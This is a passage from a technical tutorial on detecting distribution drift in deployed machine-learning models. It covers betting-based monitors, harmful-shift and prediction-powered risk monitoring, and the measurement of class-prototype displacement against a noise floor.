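An alarm goes off when the capital reaches a level $C$. *Ville's inequality* limits the chance that this ever happens without drift:

$$P(\text{there is an } n \text{ with } M_n\ge C)\le \frac1C.$$

Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches $C$, and this happens with probability $\pi$. The expected final capital is then at least $\pi C$. Because the game is fair and the capital starts at 1, this expectation cannot exceed 1, so $\pi\le 1/C$. With $C=100$, the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor is at most 1%, however often it checks.

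The drawback is lower sensitivity. With the formula above, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by $q-0.62$ per pair, where $q$ is the share of correct guesses. If the network is right 70% of the time, the capital needs about 58 pairs to reach 100. If it is right 60% of the time, it has found a real difference, but the capital still tends to shrink.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated camera images from an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained on morning and afternoon images, then supplied evening images in order, using only one from each run so that neighbouring frames would not violate exchangeability. The alarm came after 14.45 evening images on average, close to the minimum of 13. In 300 trials without a shift, the method raised two false alarms.

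Their comparison method comes from *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021). It gives each example a *conformal p-value*, which is its rank among all the examples so far according to some score, such as the distance to the nearest training example. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the gambler bets that they are not. On raw pixels from the runway images, this method took 161 steps on average to detect the shift and missed it in 34 of 100 trials. Embeddings from a pretrained network again worked better, with an average of 37 steps and one missed shift.

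Betting detects drift more slowly after a long quiet period, because the gambler gradually loses money. After 100 pairs without drift, the capital in the recency bet has typically fallen to about 0.000006, and reaching 100 then takes 44 correct guesses in a row instead of 13. Vovk and colleagues address this with a version of CUSUM that raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of $C$ since *any* earlier moment. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur, but the average wait for one is at least $C$ examples. A factory that accepts one false alarm per shift of 9,600 housings could set $C$ to 9,600.

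In the main experiment of Vovk and colleagues, a stream of white wines changed to red wines after 1,000 examples. A score based on distance to the training data used no labels and detected the change with a median delay of 29 examples. Scores based on a predictor's errors needed labels and took between 51 and 721 examples, depending on the predictor and the procedure. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) measures how much validity slows detection. A betting monitor was 20% slower than repeated testing in one comparison, and 1.8 to 2.6 times slower on clear-cut drifts in another.

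### Harmful and harmless shifts

A drift test can correctly detect a shift that does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues give two examples. They detected a shift between photographs of objects taken from the front half-circle of angles and those taken from the back half-circle, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also detected a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had treated as random samples of the same data for two decades. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

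Updating after a harmless shift wastes labels. In one of Oda's simulations only the inputs changed, and retraining took 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore propose testing a different hypothesis. Let $R_0$ be the model's *risk*, its expected loss (for instance, its error rate), on the original data, and let $\bar R_t$ be its average risk since deployment. A shift is harmful if

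$$\bar R_t>R_0+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the deterioration that the operator will tolerate. Their monitor computes an upper confidence bound on $R_0$ and a lower confidence bound on $\bar R_t$ that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee covers all times and any kind of shift, but the method needs true labels.

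Monitoring the inputs can still be useful because it can reveal a problem before the model fails. Luo and colleagues had a robot dock at a visual target and stuck one more white strip over the target after every attempt. Their input monitor raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. A monitor that counted failed dockings could not have raised an alarm before then. An input alarm can be reason enough to collect labels, even when it doesn't justify an update.

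Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a shift is harmful using only a few labels. They train a second classifier to tell recent examples from reference ones, and label only the examples it most confidently classifies as recent. If the deployed model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. This sample is biased towards the inputs least like the reference data, so it is better suited to a quick check than to estimating accuracy.

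Some methods try to measure harm without new labels. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace true errors with estimated ones and calibrate the alarm threshold to allow for imperfect estimates. In experiments on real datasets, their method detected harmful covariate, label and temporal shifts. But the estimates come from a model of where errors used to occur, and unlabelled data cannot confirm that this model still holds.

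### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A compromise is to combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas in this way. At each step, an auxiliary model labels $N$ unlabelled inputs $\tilde x_j$, and a person labels $n$ others. If $f$ is the deployed model, $\ell$ the loss and $\tilde y$ a synthetic label, the risk estimate for that step is

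$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)-\eta\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\Big].$$

The first sum estimates the risk using the auxiliary model's labels. The second corrects that estimate using the examples that have both kinds of label. In the factory, a larger classifier's labels might give an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled photographs. On the photographs that the inspector also checked, the classifier's labels give 11% and the inspector's give 14%. With $\eta=1$, the corrected estimate is 12 + (14 − 11), or 15%.

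This estimate is right on average however bad the auxiliary model is, so the false-alarm guarantee holds without any assumption about the model's quality. A good auxiliary model reduces the estimate's variance, so the lower bound can rise sooner. The weight $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels, and Zhang and colleagues set it from recent data according to how closely synthetic and true losses agree. A large weight also widens the range of possible values, which loosens the bound, so synthetic labels help only if they reduce the variance enough to make up for this.

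The experiments used one true label and 15 unlabelled examples per step, and allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is generous. In an image task with slowly increasing noise, the true average risk crossed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800, while a monitor with no labels never raised one.

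The gain was smaller for a language model answering questions that became harder from step 200 on. The average risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without them. The average alarm came at step 450 when GPT-4.1 produced the labels and at step 509 when the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B did. With the small model and a fixed weight of 1, it came at step 528, barely earlier than without synthetic labels.

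At four labels an hour, saving 40 steps, as in the image task, would bring the factory's alarm 40 hours after the limit was crossed instead of 50. That is useful, but the inspector's labeling rate would still be the main limit on how quickly the alarm could come.

Both monitors also share DDM's weakness of averaging over the whole period since deployment. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of 5 points, the average takes another 10,000 steps to reach the 15% limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests detects a problem. The guarantee then concerns the average time between false alarms, as with CUSUM.

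### Aerial images and deepfake speech

Two studies from late 2026 applied label-free detectors to realistic shifts. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on two others. The shift reduced a ResNet-18 network's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.4% on one new collection and from 97.5% to 88.2% on the other.

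They ran two-sample tests from two open-source libraries on the classifiers' embeddings, in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with window size but varied a lot between methods. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of Kolmogorov–Smirnov that adds up the gaps between the distributions instead of taking the largest, detected most shifted windows even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance detected few. However, the detection rate counts only shifted windows, so a detector that always raises an alarm would score 100%. PSI, a popular detector, behaved almost like that on small windows in Singh's experiment.

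Almansour and Tonguz report both detection and false alarm rates for detectors that judge one image at a time. The results are poor, because a single image contains little evidence about a distribution. When the threshold was low enough to flag 95% of the shifted images, these detectors also flagged between 83% and 88% of the ordinary ones.

Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, monitored four detectors that classify recordings as genuine or fake. For each of the two classes $c$, they stored the mean $\mu_c$ and the covariance $\hat\Sigma_c$ of the training embeddings (class-by-class references have other uses, which depend on how the means move). A new recording with embedding $z$ has the *Mahalanobis distance*

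$$d_c(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)},$$

which measures how far $z$ is from the mean relative to the spread of the class in that direction. A recording counts as close to a class if its distance is within the range of 95% of the training recordings. The monitor sends it for human review if it is close to both classes or to neither.

The table shows the share of recordings that triggered an alert. The number in brackets is the detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where its false positive and false negative rates are equal.

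| Detector and training data | On ASVspoof 2019 | On ASVspoof 5 | On In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 17.9% (0.1%) | 23.2% (10.9%) | 75.5% (7.0%) |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | 21.0% (1.4%) | 20.3% (17.5%) | 58.3% (7.3%) |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 99.7% (7.8%) | 78.0% (3.6%) | 90.7% (8.6%) |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 95.1% (18.2%) | 81.1% (4.4%) | 79.5% (18.2%) |

The alerts are a poor guide to how much the error rate rises. For the MHFA detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, moving to ASVspoof 5 raised the error rate from 1.4% to 17.5%, yet alerts became slightly less common. The In-the-Wild recordings raised the error rate less but nearly tripled the alerts. Some of the many alerts on familiar benchmarks reflect real drift, because the test recordings contain speakers and synthesis methods that are missing from the training data. Prokeš and colleagues found that genuine recordings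 drift as well, presumably because of new audio codecs and recording conditions.

The paper emphasizes that the monitor sharply reduces the share of fakes that the system accepts automatically. For the AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5, that share fell from 59.4% to 0.15% on the older benchmark, but the monitor sent 99.7% of those recordings for review, so people would have had to check nearly all of them. The result for the AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 is more useful. On its own benchmark, that detector accepted 3.2% of the fakes without the monitor and almost none with it, at an alert rate of 17.9%.

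### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

No label-free test can detect the tightened specification, because the photographs stay the same. Embeddings, predictions, confidence scores and estimated errors all depend only on the inputs, so the chance of an alarm stays exactly at the false-alarm rate, even with larger windows or better embeddings.

In Oda's simulations, a detector that compared only inputs found a covariate shift within 1,000 examples but missed every pure concept change. Error-based detectors raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted, which would have prompted needless retraining.

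*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that extra assumptions can widen the range of shifts a label-free test can detect. For example, if each class is known to look the same as before, a rise in the share of photographs classified as scratched is evidence of label shift. Concept shift also often comes with a change in the inputs. On INSECTS, a benchmark with documented changes in temperature, Oda found that every drift affected both the inputs and their relation to the labels. An input monitor could have detected that something had happened, but not what it was.

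Labels are needed to tell a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between input and label. Oda trains one classifier to distinguish old examples from new ones by their inputs alone, and another that also receives the labels. If the second classifier does better, the relation between input and label has changed. Oda detected this concept shift after about 1,300 examples when labels arrived immediately, and after 2,300 or 3,300 when they arrived 1,000 or 2,000 examples late.

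## Measuring how far and how fast class prototypes move

A test on all the photographs together can show that the inputs have changed, but not which class changed or in what direction. Tracking a separate prototype for each class shows both. If the prototype of the scratched housings has moved towards that of the good ones, the classifier is more likely to confuse the two. The calculations below assume a fixed encoder, because an encoder that keeps learning moves the prototypes even when the photographs haven't changed.

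### Displacement and change rate

The simplest current prototype is an average over a window. If $W_k$ is the $k$-th window and $n_{c,k}$ is the number of its examples with label or pseudo-label $c$, then

$$\hat\mu_{c,k}=\frac{1}{n_{c,k}}\sum_{i\in W_k:\,\hat y_i=c} f(x_i).$$

A monitor can instead keep an exponential average, which it adjusts after every example of the class:

$$m_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,m_c+\alpha f(x_t).$$

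This average is about as noisy as a plain mean of $(2-\alpha)/\alpha$ examples, so $\alpha=0.02$ corresponds to 99 examples. If the class jumps, the average with this $\alpha$ covers half the distance after 34 examples.

A running mean over all examples so far is less suitable for monitoring because it responds slowly to change. After 1,000 old examples, 100 new ones from a displaced class move the mean only one eleventh of the way to the class's new position. *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) uses a running mean, $p_{k+1}=(k\,p_k+f(x))/(k+1)$, to help a network retain old classes, and the slow response does no harm there. *TALON* (2026), a method for discovering new categories after deployment, shrinks each prototype update when few examples support it or the model's confidence is low. This makes the prototype steadier,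 but a class that becomes harder to recognize will also appear to move less than it does.

With a fixed reference prototype $\mu_c^{\text{ref}}$ and a time $\Delta t$ between windows, displacement and change rate are

$$d_{c,k}=\|\hat\mu_{c,k}-\mu_c^{\text{ref}}\|,\qquad r_{c,k}=\frac{\|\hat\mu_{c,k}-\hat\mu_{c,k-1}\|}{\Delta t}.$$

Suppose a class prototype starts at the reference point (3, 3) and is at (3.3, 3.4), (3.6, 3.8) and (3, 3) in the next three windows. Its displacements from the reference are 0.5, 1 and 0, while its rates are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 per window. In the last window, the displacement is 0 but the rate is at its highest, because the prototype has just returned to the reference.

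*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines the average rate of a drift as its path length divided by its duration. By the triangle inequality, the path length can't be less than the distance between start and end, so dividing that distance by the duration gives only a lower limit on the average rate.

### Scaling by the spread of a class

A one-unit shift in a prototype is hard to interpret without knowing how much the class normally varies in that direction. Scratches differ greatly in length, so the embeddings of scratched housings might have a standard deviation of 4 in the direction that reflects length, but only 0.2 in the direction that reflects the colour of the metal. A shift of one unit would then be a quarter of a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second.

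The Mahalanobis distance, which Prokeš and colleagues applied to single recordings, also corrects for this in prototypes. For a movement $v=\hat\mu_{c,k}-\mu_c^{\text{ref}}$, the distance is $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}v}$, where $\Sigma_c$ is the class's covariance matrix in the reference data. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each coordinate of $v$ by its standard deviation before computing the Euclidean distance.

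$\Sigma_c$ is hard to estimate because it has many distinct entries: 2,080 for a 64-dimensional embedding and 131,328 for a 512-dimensional one. If the class has fewer examples than the embedding has dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Even with somewhat more examples, the inverse gives too much weight to any direction in which the sample happened to vary little. In *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, Chen and Qin (2010) conclude that scaling by the covariance helps in low dimensions but hurts in high ones. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026), which compares stored class statistics with current ones, adds a small constant to every variance before using the matrix. Scaling each coordinate separately, which ignores the correlations, is cruder but needs far less data.

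### The noise floor

Two samples from an unchanged class have slightly different means. Let $\bar z_0$ be the mean of $n_0$ reference embeddings and $\bar z$ the mean of $n$ recent ones, all independent and from one distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. In coordinate $j$, which has variance $\sigma_j^2$, the difference between the means has expectation zero and variance $\sigma_j^2/n_0+\sigma_j^2/n$. The expected squared distance is the sum of these variances over all coordinates:

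$$E\,\|\bar z-\bar z_0\|^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1n\right)=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1n\right).$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances, so it is 64 for 64 dimensions with unit variance. With a reference of 1,000 examples and a recent window of 50, the expected squared distance between the two prototypes is 64 × (1/1,000 + 1/50), or about 1.34. The typical distance is the square root, about 1.2 units. With a window of 10, it is about 2.5. This typical distance is the *noise floor*, the displacement that a monitor will measure when the class has not moved.

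The floor varies little between windows. If the embeddings follow a normal distribution, 95% of windows with 50 examples give a distance between 0.96 and 1.36. An operator who sees a displacement of about 1.2 in every window could easily conclude that the class moved once and then stayed there, even if it never moved.

If the true means differ by a vector $\delta$, the expected squared distance is $\|\delta\|^2$ plus the floor, so a monitor can subtract an estimate of the floor. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a statistic of this kind, which Bai and Saranadasa proposed in 1996:

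$$T=\|\bar z-\bar z_0\|^2-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{n}-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma_0)}{n_0}.$$

$\hat\Sigma$ and $\hat\Sigma_0$ are the covariances estimated from the recent and the reference examples. On average, $T$ equals the true squared displacement, so it can be negative when the true displacement is zero. Chen and Qin's version has the same average because it leaves out the product of each example with itself, and it works when the dimension is much larger than the number of examples.

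The correction does not remove the random variation around the floor. By Chen and Qin's variance formula, the corrected squared distance in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.24 with 50 recent examples and 1.2 with 10. A single test at the 5% level then has a roughly even chance of detecting a true displacement of 0.64 units with 50 examples, or 1.4 units with 10. Both displacements are well below the corresponding noise floors, so the correction is worth making. However, it assumes the examples are independent. If 50 scratched housings come from five crates and those from the same crate are alike, the real floor is higher.

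A permutation test would also account for the noise, but it requires storing the reference embeddings. At four bytes per number, 1,000 embeddings of 64 dimensions take up 256 kB per class, compared with less than 300 bytes for the mean and the trace together.

### Why rate and displacement can disagree

The change rate compares two small windows, so its floor is higher. With 50 examples in each window, the floor is $\sqrt{64\times0.04}$, or 1.6 units per window. The table gives typical uncorrected measurements for several movements of the true prototype.

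| True movement | Change rate per window | Displacement from a reference of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 throughout | 1.2 throughout |
| A jump of 5 units | 5.2 once, then 1.6 | 5.1 from then on |
| A jump of 5 units and a return 20 windows later | 5.2 twice, otherwise 1.6 | 5.1 for 20 windows, then 1.2 |
| 0.05 units per window in a straight line | 1.6 throughout | 1.3 after 10 windows, 5.1 after 100 |

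An abrupt shift therefore produces one spike in the rate and a lasting displacement. The slow drift in the last row raises the expected rate only from 1.600 to 1.601, which no practical test will detect. But after 20 windows, the true displacement is 1 unit, and the corrected squared displacement is about four standard deviations above zero. After 100 windows, the slow drift has moved the class as far as the abrupt shift did.

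Averaging the measured rate over many windows doesn't help, because distances are never negative and their noise can't cancel. Over the 100 windows of slow drift, the measured steps would add up to about 160 units, although the prototype travelled only 5. Adding the steps as vectors cancels most of the noise, but the sum is only the displacement from the first prototype to the last. Webb and colleagues define path length as a limit over ever shorter steps, but in a finite stream, shorter steps contain fewer examples, so the measured path length grows without bound.

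The test streams of *OLC-WA* (2025), an online classification method, show the same contrast in exact numbers because their designers controlled the drift. In a stream with one abrupt change, the drift magnitude is 15.52 both from start to end and between consecutive concepts. In a stream that drifts in nine steps, it is 43.08 from start to end but averages only 4.78 between consecutive concepts.

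Displacement and rate are most useful together. A large displacement with a rate at the noise floor suggests that the class has settled in a new place and that recent examples are representative of future ones. If the rate is still well above the noise floor, a model fitted to the latest window of data may soon be out of date.

### The Yamada–Matsutani detector

Yamada and Matsutani (2023), in *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning*, designed a centroid monitor for microcontrollers, which have too little memory to store batches of data. It uses raw inputs instead of embeddings. The classifier consists of one small autoencoder per class, and it predicts the class whose autoencoder reconstructs the input with the smallest error. For each class $c$ the device stores a trained centroid $\mu_c$, a recent centroid $m_c$ and a count $n_c$. It then processes each input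 $x$ as follows:

1. If no check is running, predict the class and note the reconstruction error. If the error is below a threshold $\theta_{\text{error}}$, move on to the next input.
2. If the error reaches the threshold, start a check that lasts for $W$ inputs, including this one.
3. For each input in the check, move the recent centroid of the predicted class, $m_c\leftarrow(n_c m_c+x)/(n_c+1)$, and add 1 to $n_c$.
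4. Recompute the total distance between recent and trained centroids, $\sum_c\sum_j|m_{c,j}-\mu_{c,j}|$, over all classes $c$ and input features $j$.
5. After $W$ inputs, compare this total with a threshold $\theta_{\text{drift}}$. If it is at least as large, report drift and rebuild the model. Otherwise end the check and wait for the next unusual input.

The pseudocode makes no new predictions during a check, so it would assign all $W$ inputs to one class. This is probably an error in the pseudocode, because the accompanying text describes a prediction for each input.

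The rebuild needs no true labels. It picks new centroids that lie far apart, refines them with further inputs, and trains the autoencoders on the resulting clusters.

The total in step 4, which Yamada and Matsutani call a "drift rate", is a sum of displacements from a fixed reference. It doesn't measure speed, because the formula doesn't include time. Adding up the classes' displacements also adds up their noise, so when only one class out of twenty moves, the movement is harder to see in the total than in that class's own displacement.

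The drift threshold is the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances between the training examples and their own centroids. This rule compares how far an average moves with how widely single examples scatter. In the 64-dimensional case above, single examples lie about 8 units from their prototype, so with ordinary Euclidean distances the threshold would be about 8.7. Chance moves the mean of 50 examples by only 1.2. This threshold should rarely cause false alarms, but it detects only very large shifts.

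The running mean in step 3 makes detection even slower. If $n_c$ starts at the number of training examples, the recent centroid will have moved only a small part of the distance the class has actually shifted by the end of a short check.

The main test used two classes from NSL-KDD, a dataset of network traffic for intrusion detection. The model trained on 2,522 examples and then processed a stream of 22,701, in which the data changed at the 8,333rd example. The detectors Quant Tree and SPLL test whole batches of stored data.

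| Detector | Accuracy | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Quant Tree | 96.8% | 296 |
| SPLL | 96.3% | 296 |
| Yamada–Matsutani, $W=100$ | 96.0% | 843 |
| Yamada–Matsutani, $W=250$ | 95.5% | 993 |
| Yamada–Matsutani, $W=1{,}000$ | 92.5% | 1,263 |
| None | 83.5% | – |

The paper's summary reports an accuracy loss of 3.8 to 4.3 percentage points compared with the batch detectors, but that is for the longest window. With $W=100$ the loss is only 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the method can perform better than the summary suggests. However, all these numbers come from a single change in a single stream.

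Yamada and Matsutani attribute the long delays to the threshold, which they suggest tuning by hand. The delays support their explanation. An alarm can come only at the end of a check, so the check that raised the alarm began 743 examples after the change with the two shorter windows and 263 examples after it with the longest. Earlier checks with the shorter windows had probably fallen short of the threshold.

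On vibration data from cooling fans, with 511 features per example, the method used 69 kB of memory, compared with 619 kB for Quant Tree and 1,933 kB for SPLL. It ran on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a board with 264 kB of memory. On that board, the distance calculation took 11 milliseconds per input and the class prediction took 149 milliseconds.

In the fan data, window length also affected what counted as drift. In one stream, the vibrations of a damaged fan appeared for only 50 examples before the normal ones returned. With $W=10$, the alarm came after 22 examples. With $W=50$, it came after 62 examples, when the vibrations had been normal again for 12, so the model rebuild would have started on data that the old model could handle. With $W=150$, the alarm never came.

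### Detectors that learn an embedding

Luys and Verbeke (2025), in *Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps*, criticize the use of raw inputs because distances become less informative in high dimensions and every feature takes up memory. Their Latent Space Drift Detector (LSDD) first trains an autoencoder that separates the classes into distinct clusters. It then keeps the encoder, adds a classifier, and stores the mean and variance of each embedding coordinate for each class, which amounts to four numbers per class for a two-dimensional embedding.

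On the device, LSDD checks for sudden drift by flagging an example if any of its coordinates is further from the centroid of the predicted class than the stored variance. If the example passes, LSDD moves the centroid halfway towards it and checks for gradual drift by comparing the new centroid with the original one by the same rule. LSDD raises an alarm only if the share of flags among the last $N$ examples exceeds a threshold.

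Two choices in this design look doubtful. First, moving the prototype halfway each time is an exponential average with $\alpha=0.5$, which is as noisy as a mean of three examples, so it is poorly suited to finding gradual drift. Second, the rule compares a distance with a variance, which is a squared quantity, so the result depends on the units. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 0.01 and the rule flags nearly every normal example, while with a standard deviation of 3, the limit is 9 and it flags almost none. Comparing the distance with a multiple of the standard deviation would avoid this.

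Luys and Verbeke tested LSDD on vibrations from a motor bearing, with three sudden changes between a slow and a fast motor speed. It detected all three after 2.7 examples on average and raised no false alarms. D3, which trains a classifier to separate old data from new, detected two of the three after 8.5 examples on average. LSDD used 224 kB of memory, and its detection step was 23 times faster than D3's. However, Luys and Verbeke had tuned both methods on this dataset, and they ran them on a laptop. In one of the two best LSDD settings, one flagged example in ten was enough to raise an alarm, so the two speeds must have been very easy to tell apart. The experiment did not test the centroid check because it included no gradual drift.

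Other detectors shape the embedding so that it reflects only what matters for the classification. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2021), in *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding*, train the encoder and a centroid $C_j$ for each class together. To the usual classification loss they add

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\|f(x_i)-C_{y_i}\|^2+\log\sum_j e^{-\|f(x_i)-C_j\|}\Big]$$

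and a term that pushes the centroids apart. The first part pulls each example towards its own centroid, and the second penalizes closeness to the others. After training the centroids stay fixed, and the monitor tracks the distance from each new example to the nearest one.

To test this, Castellani and colleagues disturbed either the quarter of the features that mattered most for the classification or the quarter that mattered least. A task-sensitive detector should react only to the first. They report that theirs did so reliably on nine datasets and outperformed earlier unsupervised detectors. However, an encoder trained to ignore irrelevant features may also miss a new problem. If colour never mattered for classifying scratches and dents, the embedding may not capture a new kind of stain.

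One of their detectors also shows how easily a displacement monitor can turn into a rate monitor. It keeps an exponential average of the distances and raises an alarm when that average exceeds the reference mean plus a spread term $\sigma$. When there is no alarm, it resets the threshold to the current average plus the current $\sigma$, so the threshold rises along with a slow drift. Since each new distance has a weight of only 0.05, it has to exceed the running average by $20\sigma$ to trigger an alarm. A second, fixed threshold from the original reference data would catch the drift that this one misses.

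Attackers can exploit a reference that adapts. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) describes an intruder in an industrial control system who alters sensor readings so slowly that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector reacts. The paper's detector learns an embedding that places examples of the same class close together, compares new examples with the class means, and creates a new class once enough drifted examples have accumulated. CADE (Yang, 2021), a detector for malware, also uses class centroids and treats a program as potentially drifting if it lies far from the centroid of every known family.

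### When prototypes mislead

All of these monitors depend on assigning each example to the right class. Suppose good and scratched housings are equally common, their prototypes are 4 units apart, each class has unit spread, and the classifier draws its boundary halfway between them. If the scratched housings drift 2 units towards the good ones, half of them cross the boundary and receive the wrong pseudo-label. The other half are those that moved least, so their average gives a displacement of about 1.2 units instead of 2. The good prototype also appears to move by 0.4 units, although the good housings have not changed.

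A larger shift can produce no signal. If the scratched housings land in the middle of the good cluster, the classifier labels them all good. The scratched prototype then receives no new examples, so its displacement is zero. A monitor should therefore also track how many examples each class receives.

Something like this probably explains why one of the deepfake detectors that Prokeš and colleagues monitored made far more errors on a newer benchmark without triggering more alerts. Their distance plots show many genuine recordings from that benchmark moving away from the genuine reference and into the region of the fakes. The monitor does not flag these recordings as unfamiliar because they are still close to a reference, even though it is the wrong one.

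A few true labels can reveal this kind of error. *C-Score* (2026), a method for assessing models trained on partly labelled data, computes two centroids for each class, one from labelled examples and one from examples with confident pseudo-labels. If the two are far apart, the pseudo-labels are probably wrong. The noise floor also applies to this distance, so the check works better for good housings, which make up most of the inspector's sample, than for scratched ones.

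Movement is harder to measure for rare classes, even when every pseudo-label is right. In one hour the camera photographs about 24 scratched housings and 1,176 good ones. With references of 1,000 examples each, the noise floor is about 1.65 units for the scratched class and 0.34 for the good one. If neither class has changed, the scratched one still appears to have moved almost five times as far, so ranking classes by raw displacement would put it first every hour. Waiting for 50 scratched housings lowers its noise floor to 1.2 but takes about two hours.

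Wrong pseudo-labels also affect the prototype of a rare class more. Suppose the classifier finds 90% of scratched housings and wrongly labels 1% of good ones as scratched. When 2% of housings are scratched, good ones make up 35% of everything labelled scratched. If a worn tool raises the share of scratched housings to 20%, that figure falls to 4%. This label shift moves the scratched prototype, which looks like a change in the class even though neither class has changed its appearance.

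A class can also change without moving its mean. If its standard deviation doubles in all 64 dimensions, more of its examples cross the boundary, but the true displacement is zero. The uncorrected displacement rises from 1.2 to 2.3, only because the noise has increased, and the corrected one stays around zero. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, cover this case with DriftLens, which compares embeddings both overall and for each label by the Fréchet distance. For two normal distributions, its square is

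$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The doubled spread adds 64 × (1 + 4 − 4), or 64, to the squared distance, so the distance is 8 units. The method needs batches large enough to estimate the covariances. Luys and Verbeke point out that storing the covariances could be a problem on a small device.

Even the covariance can miss a split within a class. If some dents are shallow and others deep, and the two groups drift apart, the mean may stay put while one group crosses the boundary. The covariance will change if the groups move far enough, but it won't show which one is crossing. Some methods therefore monitor several sub-clusters per class, including SAIL (*Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams*, 2026). *AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues, 2025) represents each batch as a network of nodes, estimates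 how the nodes have moved since the previous batch, and shifts the stored examples of each class by the same movement. This lets the classifier follow a slow drift without new labels, provided the classes don't move too far between batches.

A single centroid per class sometimes works about as well as a more detailed representation. In experiments on malware detection, *SEED* (2026) compared distances to one centroid per class with cosine distances to all labelled examples, using a measure of performance over time. With 5% of the data labelled, the centroid scored slightly lower on two datasets (0.842 against 0.855 and 0.904 against 0.910) and slightly higher on BODMAS (0.766 against 0.754). With 10% labelled, the difference on BODMAS grew to 0.791 against 0.719. These scores measure classification, so they only suggest that one centroid can summarize a class well enough to monitor it.

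Swapped labels are a harder case. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) includes a test that gives one class's examples a different label while the inputs stay the same. Prototypes built from pseudo-labels don't move at all in such a test. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) found the same limitation on credit data, where changing only the labels left every label-free metric identical to its baseline in all ten monitoring windows. An alarm during such a change can also be a coincidence. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a standard input monitor raised occasional alerts while the relation between input and label weakened, but it had also raised them before the change, and they did not become more common as the drift grew.

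Prototypes computed from true labels, by contrast, move a lot when the meaning of the labels changes. If "good" and "scratched" swap, each prototype moves by the full distance between the classes. The tightened specification has a smaller effect. It adds housings with hairline marks to the scratched class, and if each kind makes up 2% of production, the scratched prototype moves halfway towards the hairline marks. But the inspector, labelling four randomly chosen housings an hour, needs about 62 hours to find ten examples of the enlarged class, and with ten examples the noise floor is 2.5 units.

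An error monitor makes better use of scarce labels, because every labelled example counts towards the error rate, whatever its class. The system in *Incremental Learning with Concept Drift Detection and Prototype-based Embeddings for Graph Stream Classification* (Malialis, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks accuracy first. It compares recent accuracy with a reference window and recomputes the prototypes from recent labelled examples only when accuracy has fallen far enough.

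## Telling a change in the data from a change in the model's own features

The calculations so far assumed a fixed encoder. If an update changes the encoder, comparing today's embeddings with a prototype from before the update measures both the change in the encoder and any real change in the housings.

Let $\mu(f,P)$ be the mean embedding of a class when encoder $f$ processes photographs from distribution $P$. Suppose an update replaces encoder $f_0$ with $f_1$ while the data change from $P_0$ to $P_1$. The total movement is then

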